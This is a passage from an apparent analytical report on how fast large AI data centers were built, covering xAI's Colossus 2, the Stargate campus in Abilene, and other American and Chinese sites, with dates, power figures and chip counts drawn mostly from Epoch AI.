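For Colossus 2, xAI could not repeat the quick supply of chips it had got from Tesla's orders. By September 2025 it had a promised allocation from Nvidia but still had to raise the money. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first cluster at $9.1 billion, most of it for servers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the building to be ready before the chips were, and large-scale training to begin early in 2026. A state that already held its chips could have matched xAI's progress on the building and then started training with less delay.

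### Turbines across the state line

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, near the Mississippi border. In mid-2025 xAI bought a disused Duke Energy power plant across the border in Southaven and ran power lines from there to the Colossus 2 warehouse. It installed Tesla Megapack batteries at the Memphis end. The Greater Memphis Chamber could therefore truthfully say that the new site would have no turbines in Memphis, where the turbines at Colossus 1 had caused much opposition.

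It also changed the regulator. Mississippi allowed xAI to run temporary turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen the site because approval was faster there. The first two clusters came online within those 12 months, and the third about when they ended.

In mid-September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted seven 35 MW turbines running, for a total of 245 MW. The first cluster and its cooling would need about 335 MW at full load, using Epoch AI's usual ratio. xAI therefore needed more generators before it could run the whole cluster at full load, which is another reason to prefer the October date to one in early September.

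The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. The NAACP alleges that the company unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines for Colossus 2, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

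Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports that the Trump administration asked to join the NAACP's suit against xAI and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection. xAI separately told an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives the opposing view that citizen suits are often a community's last resort when regulators fail to act.

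The judge rejected the government's request in October 2026 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. xAI had argued that its turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, but the judge found that they were not, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed and does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

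Mississippi has upheld a permit for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026). That helps xAI from now on, but it doesn't settle whether the company needed a permit for the turbines it ran earlier. So far the dispute has not stopped the site from growing.

The grid has supplied very little of Colossus 2's power, and xAI was still waiting for its main grid connection 21 months after land clearing began. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found no utility power at the site in mid-2026. On August 20 the TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW, with xAI building the lines and transformers. Musk wrote on November 29 that crews were connecting the site at 500 kilovolts, which would bring "almost a gigawatt" more. Voltgrid News found no confirmation of that figure from the TVA and no date for the connection.

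### The gigawatt forecast and what happened

Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing SemiAnalysis, described 200 MW in six months and said Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months later, around the end of 2025. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach a gigawatt in February 2026, 12 months after construction started. Finke also gives 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build.

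Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported on January 18 that Musk said he had launched the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and expected it to reach 1.5 gigawatts by April. Epoch AI disagreed the next day. Its analysts found too little cooling to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, and they moved their forecast to May. Their database lists 239 MW of IT power for January, or about 335 MW of facility power. Musk's one-gigawatt claim was about four times the first figure and three times the second.

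Epoch AI forecast when the site would reach a gigawatt of facility power, which at the usual ratio means about 714 MW of IT power. The site had 490 MW on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15, so it passed 714 MW between those dates, 13 to 15.5 months after land clearing began. The November forecast was five to fifteen weeks too early, and the January revision, which moved the date to May, was probably about right.

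The June figure is less certain than the earlier ones because it relies on the chip count SpaceX expected for its next expansion. Epoch AI's analysts checked the figure against the equipment they could see and found cooling for about 850 MW and generation for about 900 MW. Both are a little short of 946 MW but well within the method's margin of error.

On June 1, SpaceX's prospectus put the combined "compute power" of the two Colossus sites at about 1.0 gigawatt. Based on the prospectus's power figures per chip, Colossus 1 accounts for about 320 MW and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 for 430 MW. That leaves roughly 250 MW, so more than half of the third cluster was probably in place two weeks before Epoch AI's date. The gigawatt was spread over two sites, which weakens SpaceX's claim to have deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

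It is less clear when the IT power alone passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to an Amazon site in Indiana. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which made Colossus 2 the largest known AI data center. The later figure is the better one to use. Adding the 340 MW at Colossus 1 gives about 1.6 gigawatts, close to the 1.7 gigawatts that SpaceX reported for the whole company on September 30. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 therefore reached a gigawatt between 15.5 and 21 months after the start.

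Epoch AI's latest estimate corresponds to about 580,000 chips. In late September, Musk said that 550,000 were running, the same number he had advertised in January. He also promised 660,000 more by the end of the year (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！* (2026), gives his schedule as three batches of 220,000, due that weekend, by the end of November and by the end of December.

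If xAI had kept to that schedule, the site would have had 990,000 chips by the end of November, about 70% more than Epoch AI's estimate implies. All 1.21 million chips would need about 2.6 gigawatts of IT power, while the Southaven permit covers 1.2 gigawatts of turbines. Epoch AI's estimate may be some weeks out of date, but the shortage of power makes it more likely that xAI has fallen behind.

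### The first block and the ones after it

xAI took 233 days to bring the first 239 MW online. In the next 239 days it added 707 MW, three times as much. The site already had a building, a crew, power lines from Southaven and a cooling design that worked, so each new block needed fewer steps.

The gain was not immediate. By Epoch AI's dates, the second cluster arrived 169 days after the first, about as long as the 168 days xAI had needed to double Colossus 1. The second block at Colossus 2 had about 80% more IT power, but the wait between clusters was still much longer than the two months a reader of the prospectus might expect.

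The 70-day gap before the third cluster also exaggerates xAI's speed, but for a different reason. The January image, taken five months before the June date, already shows two more arrays of coolers under construction alongside the one for the second cluster. xAI was working on several blocks at once, so the gaps between their coming online were shorter than the time each took to build.

A block that needs a new building takes even longer. In June 2026 the roof of Building 3 was half complete, and Epoch AI expects the building to be finished more than eight months later, on February 25, 2027. That would bring the site to 1,531 MW, the level Musk had promised for April 2026.

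If a state breaking a compute cap has chips and an empty building, the time to first capacity applies, which at Colossus 2 was six to eight months from the first visible work. The shorter intervals apply if the state already runs a large site with spare floor space and power, perhaps one that the agreement allows for other purposes. If such a site grew as fast as Colossus 2, inspectors who found it at the size Colossus 2 had reached in October 2025 would have less than eight months before it was four times as large.

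## Stargate in Abilene: a campus built on open land

The eight buildings of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, stand on land that was open until mid-2024. The first building took 483 days from land clearing to full operation, about twice as long as the first cluster at Colossus 2 took, which has more than double the IT power. But Crusoe, the developer, already had the other seven buildings under construction when the first one opened, and less than a year later Oracle had chips in six of the eight.

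### Four companies and when they joined

Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land and the electrical works. Crusoe leases land from Lancium and builds the data centers, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Lancium*. Oracle leases the buildings and fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI trains and runs its models on those chips.

Lancium originally planned the Abilene campus for bitcoin mining and other uses that need a lot of electricity, as CoinDesk (2021) reported when the company announced the project in December 2021. The campus would start at 200 MW, with room for more than a gigawatt. That year the city of Abilene annexed more than 800 acres for the project, and the city and county approved tax abatements. Lancium looks for sites at points on the transmission system where wind and solar farms often produce more power than the lines can handle, according to EnergyTech's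 *Lancium Breaks Ground on Company's Abilene Clean Campus*.

Crusoe was designing the Abilene buildings by March 2024. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), the law firm that advised it on the deal, described two 100 MW data centers as the first phase of a 1.2-gigawatt project. According to Raffetto's *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (2025), Oracle was the original intended tenant. OpenAI's role became public in January 2025, when President Trump announced the Stargate project. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists Abilene as Stargate's first location and the investment company SoftBank as another partner. But heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

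### Preparation before the land clearing

When crews cleared the land, the site already had a substation that could supply 200 MW, connected to an existing transmission line 300 feet away. Work on it began in May 2022, two years before the clearing, according to *Abilene Data Center Development*, a project page by Mortenson, the contractor that built the substation.

Epoch AI estimates that each building uses 147 MW of facility power, so 200 MW would run one building and about a third of another. In the second half of 2024, Mortenson enlarged the substation by moving in a transformer from another substation nearby, which let Crusoe avoid the long wait for a new one. Mortenson gives no capacity for the enlarged substation, but Epoch AI judges that it could power the first two buildings.

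Crusoe also began designing the campus before land clearing started. In March 2024, about 25 architects, engineers and contractors met in Crusoe's San Francisco office to plan the building and the schedule, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. The structural engineers had two weeks to produce designs good enough for ordering steel and less than six weeks to finish the detailed models. Fabricated steel reached the site within the first three months.

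Crusoe also ordered other equipment early. An executive of Rosendin, the electrical contractor, recalled that the equipment was "on site waiting for our electricians to go install it" (Bernstein, 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*). The executive also credited the city with issuing permits quickly.

The 483 days therefore leave out at least two months of design work and a substation that would have taken many months to build. Counting from Lancium's announcement in 2021 would overstate the build time, because Lancium spent more than two years preparing a site for bitcoin miners, without the urgency of an AI project.

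### From cleared land to two working buildings

Epoch AI dates the land clearing to May 31, 2024. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) gives June 1 as the start of work on Building 1. These two dates may not be independent, because Epoch AI uses filings like this one as evidence. Crusoe also gives June. Bernstein gives late July, which is probably when the building contractors arrived after the ground was ready.

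According to state filings, the shell of Building 1 was to be built from June 1, 2024 to May 30, 2025, and the fit-out was to run from December 12, 2024 to September 15, 2025. Crews were thus supposed to start installing power and cooling 169 days before the shell was complete.

Crusoe (2025) said on September 30, 2025 that Oracle had begun delivering racks in June and that early training and inference (running finished models for users) had already started. It gave no date for the first training job. Oracle (2025) had said in a fact sheet a week earlier that OpenAI's work started "less than a year after construction broke ground". With racks arriving in June 2025, this best fits a groundbreaking in July 2024. If so, the first training started in June or July 2025, 12 to 14 months after the land clearing.

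W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) dates the first racks to early 2025 instead. That seems too early, because Building 1 was then still months from completion and Crusoe dates them to June.

Crusoe also stated that the first two buildings had power within a year of the start. On September 23, 2025, Oracle's fact sheet listed one building as running and seven still under construction, which supports Epoch AI's date of September 26 for Building 1 alone. Some later, less precise accounts treat the first two buildings as both open by September or October.

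Epoch AI's date for Building 2, December 24, 2025, comes from the state filing for its fit-out, and chip deliveries are consistent with it. Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 chips to Abilene, it reported in its results for the quarter that ended in November 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers but with Escalating Capex and Guidance Pressure*. Two buildings together hold about 100,000 chips, so this was nearly enough to fill both. On March 9, 2026, Oracle first stated clearly that both were "completely operational", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

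The table separates what the companies have stated from what Epoch AI has inferred.

| Date | Event | Days since land clearing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing starts | 0 | Epoch AI's inference; Crusoe gives June |
| June 2025 | First racks arrive | 366–395 | Company statement |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 in full operation | 483 | Epoch AI's inference; Oracle reported one building running three days earlier |
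| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 in full operation | 572 | Epoch AI's inference from a planned date |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation | 722 | Epoch AI's inference |
| September 10, 2026 | Six buildings and 618 MW delivered | 832 | Company statement; the last handover may have been earlier |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation | 884 | Epoch AI's estimate, unconfirmed |

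The choice of start date changes the result as much here as it did in Memphis. The next table is in months because some of the start dates are public only to the month.

| Counted from | First racks | Building 1 | Six buildings | All eight, if the estimate holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022: work on the first substation | 37 | 40 | 52 | 54 |
| March 2024: design meeting | 15 | 18 | 30 | 32 |
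| May 31, 2024: land clearing | 12–13 | 16 | 27 | 29 |
| Late July 2024: start given by Bernstein | 11 | 14 | 26 | 27 |

The March 2024 row is the closest match for a state that has chips and a site with a working substation but no building.

Abilene has been used for a large training run. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors on the September 2026 earnings call that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. He did not say how many of the site's chips the run used. Crusoe plans to join hundreds of thousands of chips across the eight buildings in a single network, but neither Crusoe nor Oracle has given a date for the first run on all of them.

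### Eight buildings at once

If the November estimate is right, seven more buildings opened in the 401 days after Building 1, an average of one every 57 days. Up to September 10, the average was one every 70 days, which Oracle's statement supports. Building 2 opened 89 days after Building 1, Buildings 3 and 4 opened 150 days after that, and Buildings 5 and 6 opened another 110 days later. According to the estimate, the last two opened only 52 days after Buildings 5 and 6.

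These buildings all took far longer than 57 days to build. State filings list the start of work as March 21, 2025 for Buildings 3 and 4, May 26 for Building 5, and June 9 for Buildings 6 and 7. For Building 8, they list only the start of fit-out, June 23. Based on these dates and Epoch AI's, each of the six buildings took between 428 and 510 days. Building 1 took 482 days from its filed start.

The later buildings took about as long as the first, even though the crews had more experience by then. Crusoe saved time by working on them all at once. Eight buildings put up one after another at the pace of Building 1 would have taken more than ten years.

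Satellite images and company posts confirm that construction of the buildings overlapped. When Building 1 opened in September 2025, Building 3 already had some of its cooling units and Building 4 had a roof. Less than two months later, Crusoe marked the completion of the eighth building's steel frame. An observer in September would have seen one working building, but the campus had six within a year.

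Crews could overlap their work so much because the buildings are nearly identical. Each has four 25 MW data halls joined by a central utility hall, and ENR reports that a hall takes about ten months from the start of work to receiving power. A crew that finished its task in the first hall moved to the third, while the crew from the second moved to the fourth. DPR Construction, the lead builder, limited the outer walls to four types of prefabricated panel and enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks. When a change of equipment threatened to delay the project by 154 days, the contractors worked together to reduce the delay to 28.

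The filings are plans, and some of them can't be taken literally. The fit-out of Building 3 has the same start and end dates as its shell. At Building 7, the fit-out was to start a week before the shell and finish six months before it. Oracle took over Buildings 5 and 6 at least 77 and 102 days, respectively, before their shells were due to be finished according to the filings. The start dates are more reliable, since they fit the images and Crusoe's March 2025 announcement that the second phase had begun.

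Crusoe publicly planned to finish the whole campus by mid-2026 but missed that date. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational. Five days later, its *Changelog* (2026) cut that to two and moved the estimate for the last two buildings from July to November. Bernstein gives December 2027 for the first two phases, but this is probably a mistake, because the article gives the same date for a third phase. Oracle had already delivered three-quarters of the first two phases by September 2026.

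### Chip deliveries as a check

Oracle's delivery figures provide a check on Epoch AI's later dates that doesn't rely on images. Magouyrk reported 131,000 chips delivered at Abilene in the quarter that ended in August 2026. That was 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before, so the earlier quarter must have had about 69,000. Adding the 96,000 delivered by November 2025 gives 296,000, almost exactly the 300,000 that six buildings with 50,000 chips each would hold.

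Oracle appears to have delivered very few chips between December and February. The old substation could power only the first two buildings, and the new one was not fully live until March 10, so Oracle had little reason to install chips in halls without power.

By the same arithmetic, the campus had about 165,000 chips at the end of May, enough for three buildings and part of a fourth. At the summer's average rate, Oracle would have filled Building 4 around June 25. Epoch AI dates both Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23, which is probably about a month too early for Building 4. This assumes that each building holds the full 50,000 chips, which matches the campus total of about 400,000 in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*.

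The delivery rate supports Epoch AI's estimate for the last two buildings. At the summer rate, Oracle would need about 70 days from the end of August, or until November 9, to deliver another 100,000 chips. However, neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have confirmed by early December that Buildings 7 and 8 are running. Both had roofs in late July but were still being fitted out. If they were still not running on December 5, the average gap between buildings has grown from 57 days to at least 62.

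### Power for a gigawatt

The second phase needed far more electricity than the first substation could supply. Mortenson began building a second one, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, in spring 2025, around the time Crusoe started on Buildings 3 and 4. The first transformer went live about nine months later, on December 19, 2025. Epoch AI's analysts described the substation as "close to completion" in an image from January 15, 2026, although part of it had been working for almost four weeks. Someone relying on images could therefore have concluded that power arrived later than it did.

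Transformers have long lead times, and three of the five that the new substation needed were not available on schedule. Mortenson installed temporary ones so that the whole substation could go live on March 10, 2026, and expected to finish replacing them by October.

Crusoe also added a gas power plant. Its capacity is 340 MW, according to ENR, enough for a little over two of the eight buildings. Half of the ten turbines were in place in late September 2025, and the plant looked complete in March 2026, when the new substation became fully live. Oracle plans to eventually use the plant as backup instead of diesel generators. That is plausible, since the two substations together can supply about 1.2 GW, roughly what the campus needs at full load. In April 2026, though, Epoch AI still described the campus's power as a mix of gas and grid.

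### Seven thousand workers

The number of workers rose quickly once Crusoe was building all eight buildings. ENR reported 2,785 people on site in late July 2025 and an expected peak of nearly 5,000. By September, Oracle's fact sheet listed more than 6,400 construction workers a day, and in November Crusoe put the number at 7,000. The first two buildings had taken about 2.75 million hours of work by May 2025, roughly what 1,400 people working full time would do in a year.

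Abilene could not supply so many workers itself, so Rosendin brought in electricians and other staff from 37 states. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that data centers have caused a housing crisis in the city.

### What open land cost and what it gained

According to the filings for Building 1, crews spent 195 days preparing the ground and building the shell before the planned start of the fit-out on December 12, 2024. The building was in full operation 288 days after that date. Starting with a suitable empty building could have saved Crusoe about six and a half months, and perhaps somewhat more, because the fit-out crews would not have had to work around an unfinished shell.

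Most of the 483 days would have remained even if a building had already been there. Even 288 days is longer than xAI needed for the first cluster at either Memphis site, counted from the first visible work, so the missing building explains only part of the difference. Crusoe was also installing a permanent plant, and Oracle took about three months after the first racks arrived to fill the building with chips.

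In return, Crusoe could design the halls for liquid-cooled racks and build the same design eight times. The finished campus will have about a million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power, nearly two and a half times what xAI fitted into the factory at Colossus 1. A site can also reach that size without starting from open land, as Colossus 2 did when it passed 824 MW by June 2026 using a warehouse and the land beside it.

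The campus also has a more lasting power supply than the sites in Memphis. Its new substation has a spare transformer already in service, so engineers can replace a faulty one with little interruption.

Room to build did not guarantee further growth. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but that it and Oracle dropped the expansion because the additional power was at least a year away. Microsoft has since taken the adjacent 900-megawatt site, where Crusoe is putting up two more buildings and plans a second gas plant.

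## How typical these builds are: other large sites in the United States and China

xAI had a cluster running at each of its Memphis sites within eight months of the first visible work. No other company has come close to that at the largest American sites. Amazon took 16 months in New Carlisle, Indiana, about as long as Crusoe and Oracle took to open the first building at Abilene. Microsoft took 30 months at one of its Fairwater campuses and 33 at the other. Three campuses that companies began between late 2024 and late 2025 still have nothing running.

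In China, the energy company Envision reportedly built a first phase of 120 MW in less than a year. Huawei took 20 months to open a first building of 42 MW at its Horinger campus, the best-documented Chinese site.

### Seven American campuses

The table uses Epoch AI's dates for seven sites outside Memphis and Abilene, with months since land clearing in parentheses. Analysts inferred some of the dates in the "reached" columns from images. The dates for one gigawatt of facility power come from multiplying Epoch AI's IT power figures by 1.2 and by 1.4, its two usual ratios, and are shown as ranges where the two ratios give different dates.

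| Site | Land clearing | First operation, reached | First operation, forecast | 1 GW, reached | 1 GW, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Feb 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 (16) | | Mar 23, 2026 (25) | |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Apr 9, 2023 | Oct 14, 2025 (30) | | | None at the projected size |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 14, 2023 | Apr 16, 2026 (33) | | | Feb 2027 to May 2028 (43–58) |
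| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | Apr 14, 2022 | Oct 14, 2025 (42) | | | Jan to July 2027 (57–63) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Dec 20, 2024 | | Dec 31, 2028 (48) | | Dec 31, 2028 (48) |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Aug 1, 2025 | | Aug 15, 2027 (24) | | Apr 4, 2028 (32) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oct 1, 2025 | | Dec 31, 2028 (39) | | Dec 31, 2028 (39) |

Amazon's first opening was slightly larger than Microsoft's at either Fairwater campus. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power as running on June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings. The gigawatt date is less certain because it assumes that Buildings 12 to 16 took as long to finish as earlier ones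 had from a similar stage of construction.

DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives a much shorter build time for the same seven buildings. It counts from September 2024, seven months after crews began clearing the land, and has the buildings running within seven months, about two months before Epoch AI's date. It also describes the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

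Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses took about twice as long. The developer QTS built the Atlanta site for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates its first two buildings, with 321 MW, to October 14, 2025. One of them looked ready earlier, but Microsoft's design pairs the buildings, so the analysts waited for the second. The estimated date for the next pair is June 14, 2026. In mid-May, equipment was still lying around one of those buildings.

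Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* takes the site's opening date from a post by Microsoft. Building 1's cooling and backup generators looked complete from above on September 26, 2025, more than six months before Microsoft declared the site operational, so an observer with only satellite images could have dated the opening that much too early.

Prometheus has the longest time in the table partly because Meta did not begin it as an AI cluster. GlobeSt, a real estate news site, reports that Meta started a conventional data center there in 2017 and switched it to frontier AI work in early 2025. The first building took less than ten months from that change of plan. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts that building at 76 MW and the campus at 368 MW by January 18, 2026. A state with conventional data centers under construction might also switch them to AI work.

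At Hyperion, construction has run well ahead of the power supply. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, three of the nine buildings were complete by September 19, 2026, and their cooling was almost fully installed. Epoch still expects nothing to run there until the end of 2028, when the local utility plans to have 1,508 MW of gas turbines working next to the campus. On that schedule, the finished buildings would sit idle for about two years. Epoch's assumption is cautious, since Meta could bring in temporary generators, as xAI did in Memphis, and open some buildings sooner.

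The two Stargate campuses are at an earlier stage. At Shackelford, the developer Vantage promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to be running in August 2027. In New Mexico, Cleanview found that crews had not begun to build upward by April 2026, seven months after construction started, whereas fabricated steel had arrived at Abilene within three months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports structural work on the main buildings by late June. It gives a single date for the whole 1,750 MW campus, which is a year later than the date in the stormwater permit because the analysts added a year as a margin.

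Vantage, SoftBank and other companies have started four more Stargate sites, in Texas, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected three of them to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, about three years after work began. It gave no date for the small Ohio site, where the town has since banned further data centers.

### Forecasts that slipped

In November 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power. The whole range was a forecast, since no site in the database had reached a gigawatt by then. GlobeSt described the range as the time from construction to operation, but a site can start operating years before it reaches a gigawatt.

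Epoch AI expected five sites to pass a gigawatt in 2026, and all five missed their dates:

- New Carlisle was due in January and got there around March 23.
- Colossus 2 was due in February and got there between April and June.
- Fairwater Atlanta was due in March as a borderline case. Its 636 MW of IT power implies 760 to 890 MW for the facility, and Epoch AI projects no further growth.
- Prometheus was due in May and will probably get there in the first half of 2027.
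- Abilene was due in July but had only six buildings in September, about 880 MW.

On current dates, build times range from a little over a year at Colossus 2 to about five years at Prometheus. Prometheus had an unusual start, and without it the longest build time is about four years.

Forecasts for first operation have been somewhat more accurate. Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and it opened on April 16. But the forecast for Hyperion's first phase has moved from January to December 2028, and the date for Shackelford's first building moved by more than seven months between Epoch AI's June and July lists. One forecast was too late. In June, Epoch AI expected the third cluster at Colossus 2 by July 1, but it later dated that cluster to June 15.

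Meta tried to save time at Prometheus by housing chips in tents. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes them as aluminum frames with a weatherproof fabric cover, which Meta calls "rapid deployment structures". They went up quickly. Crews began clearing the northern part of the campus around June 1, 2025. One tent there had a roof by mid-October, and five had roofs by January 2026.

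Those tents were still idle at the end of August 2026 because they were waiting for a gas plant. Cleanview reports that the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW plants for the campus and aimed to finish both in the third quarter. Infrared drone video from August 31 showed warm roof vents on four of the six southern tents and about 69% of the turbine capacity running at the plant next to them. Those two shares match closely, which makes this some of the best evidence for any date at the campus. Epoch AI expected the first six northern tents to start by November 30. That would be 18 months after land clearing, two months longer than Abilene's first permanent building took.

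SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) ranks a Meta tent project as the fastest of 138 American projects scheduled for 2025. It dates the land clearing to April 27, 2025 and the first structures to June 22, 56 days later. But it doesn't name the site or give a date for the chips going online, so it is good evidence only of how fast Meta can put up a data center's shell.

Epoch AI has also revised its figures for dates it once listed as observed. In June 2026 it credited Prometheus with about 760,000 H100-equivalents on May 28, which made the campus the largest in the world. By October it had cut the figure for that period to 419,000, well behind New Carlisle's 686,000. Epoch AI's latest summary lists Prometheus at 676 MW. In October it had projected exactly that figure for November 30, so the listing may be a forecast whose date has passed. The last observed level was 471 MW.

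### China

China has more data center capacity than any country except the United States. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), who work with SemiAnalysis, count over 24 gigawatts there across more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The paper puts the pace of construction at "100MW in 12 months", half the two years SpaceX gives as the industry benchmark for a greenfield site of that size.

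Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, fits that pace. SemiAnalysis visited it in September 2026 and found that Envision had built the first 120 MW in less than a year, at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* reports that operation began on August 6, 2026. If both reports are right, construction began after early August 2025. Envision is also adding its own wind farms and batteries alongside the data halls.

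The end date probably marks the completion of the buildings and their power supply. Envision is the landlord, and it has allocated the 120 MW to two Chinese technology companies that would need to install the chips. None of the reports identifies the chips or gives a number already running. It is unclear whether the 120 MW is IT power or facility power. The reports also differ on the planned size, with Tom's Hardware giving 800 MW in four phases and Enerdata giving 2 GW.

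Envision's description of Galaxy is greatly overstated. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, calls it "the world's largest single AI computing facility". At 120 MW, Galaxy has about a tenth of the IT power of Colossus 2, and less than another campus in the same city. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists that campus at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, and names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a possible user.

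The evidence for Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is much better. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* draws on seven high-resolution images, and an official ceremony dates the start to October 8, 2023.

| Date | Event at Horinger | Months since land clearing | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 running | 20 | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 running | 31 | 87 MW |
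| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 running | 34 | 170 MW |
| December 22, 2026 | Building 2 running (forecast) | 38 | 216 MW |
| February 17, 2028 | Building 6 running (forecast) | 52 | 351 MW |

The analysts judged that the first three buildings were running. Their evidence included colored fringes around the cooling fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades turn. The fringes are direct evidence that the cooling was on, but not of how many chips it served.

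Horinger was not built especially fast. Its earlier buildings took an average of about two years to go from the start of the shell to roughly full use, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. In February 2025, Building 4 was structurally complete except for several cooling towers, but it did not start running until 442 days later. The images don't show why, but Huawei may have been short of cooling equipment, chips or customers. A state that already had its chips would face only some of those delays.

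The power figures also assume that Huawei's halls are as full as the district average, though they could be much fuller or emptier. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. In its entry for the campus, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole district. Applied to 286 MW, that gives about 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW forecast for December.

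Huawei's chips are a further handicap because they require about two and a half times as much power and cooling as the chips at Colossus 2 for the same computing. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, from a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Cottier and Bye put its computing power at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's, but Epoch AI later raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the share to 5.5%. Horinger's IT power is about 14% of Colossus 2's. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW with Horinger's chips, but only 85 MW with those at Colossus 2.

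Newer chips may not close that gap soon. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who say the AI company DeepSeek will use Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects the same chip in Horinger's Building 6. At the ratios Epoch uses for that building, 160,000 of these chips would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents and draw 284 MW. DeepSeek's cluster would have slightly less computing power than Horinger has today.

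### Which builds enter the record

Companies advertise their fastest builds and choose which start and end dates to count. Amazon's build time at New Carlisle rises from seven months to 16 when land clearing is included, and the 91 days SpaceX claims for the first cluster at Colossus 2 rises to 233. Owners of slow projects have no similar reason to publish a build time, so outsiders usually have to work it out from images and permits.

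Trackers concentrate on the largest sites. Epoch AI generally ranks candidate sites by computing capacity, though it accepts smaller ones abroad to improve its coverage. Its 99 sites average about 160 MW of IT power. The 138 projects that SynMax followed, which made up 82% of the capacity added in the United States in 2025, average about 65 MW. SynMax found that large projects often finished at least as fast as small ones, so the focus on large sites may not distort estimates of build times much.

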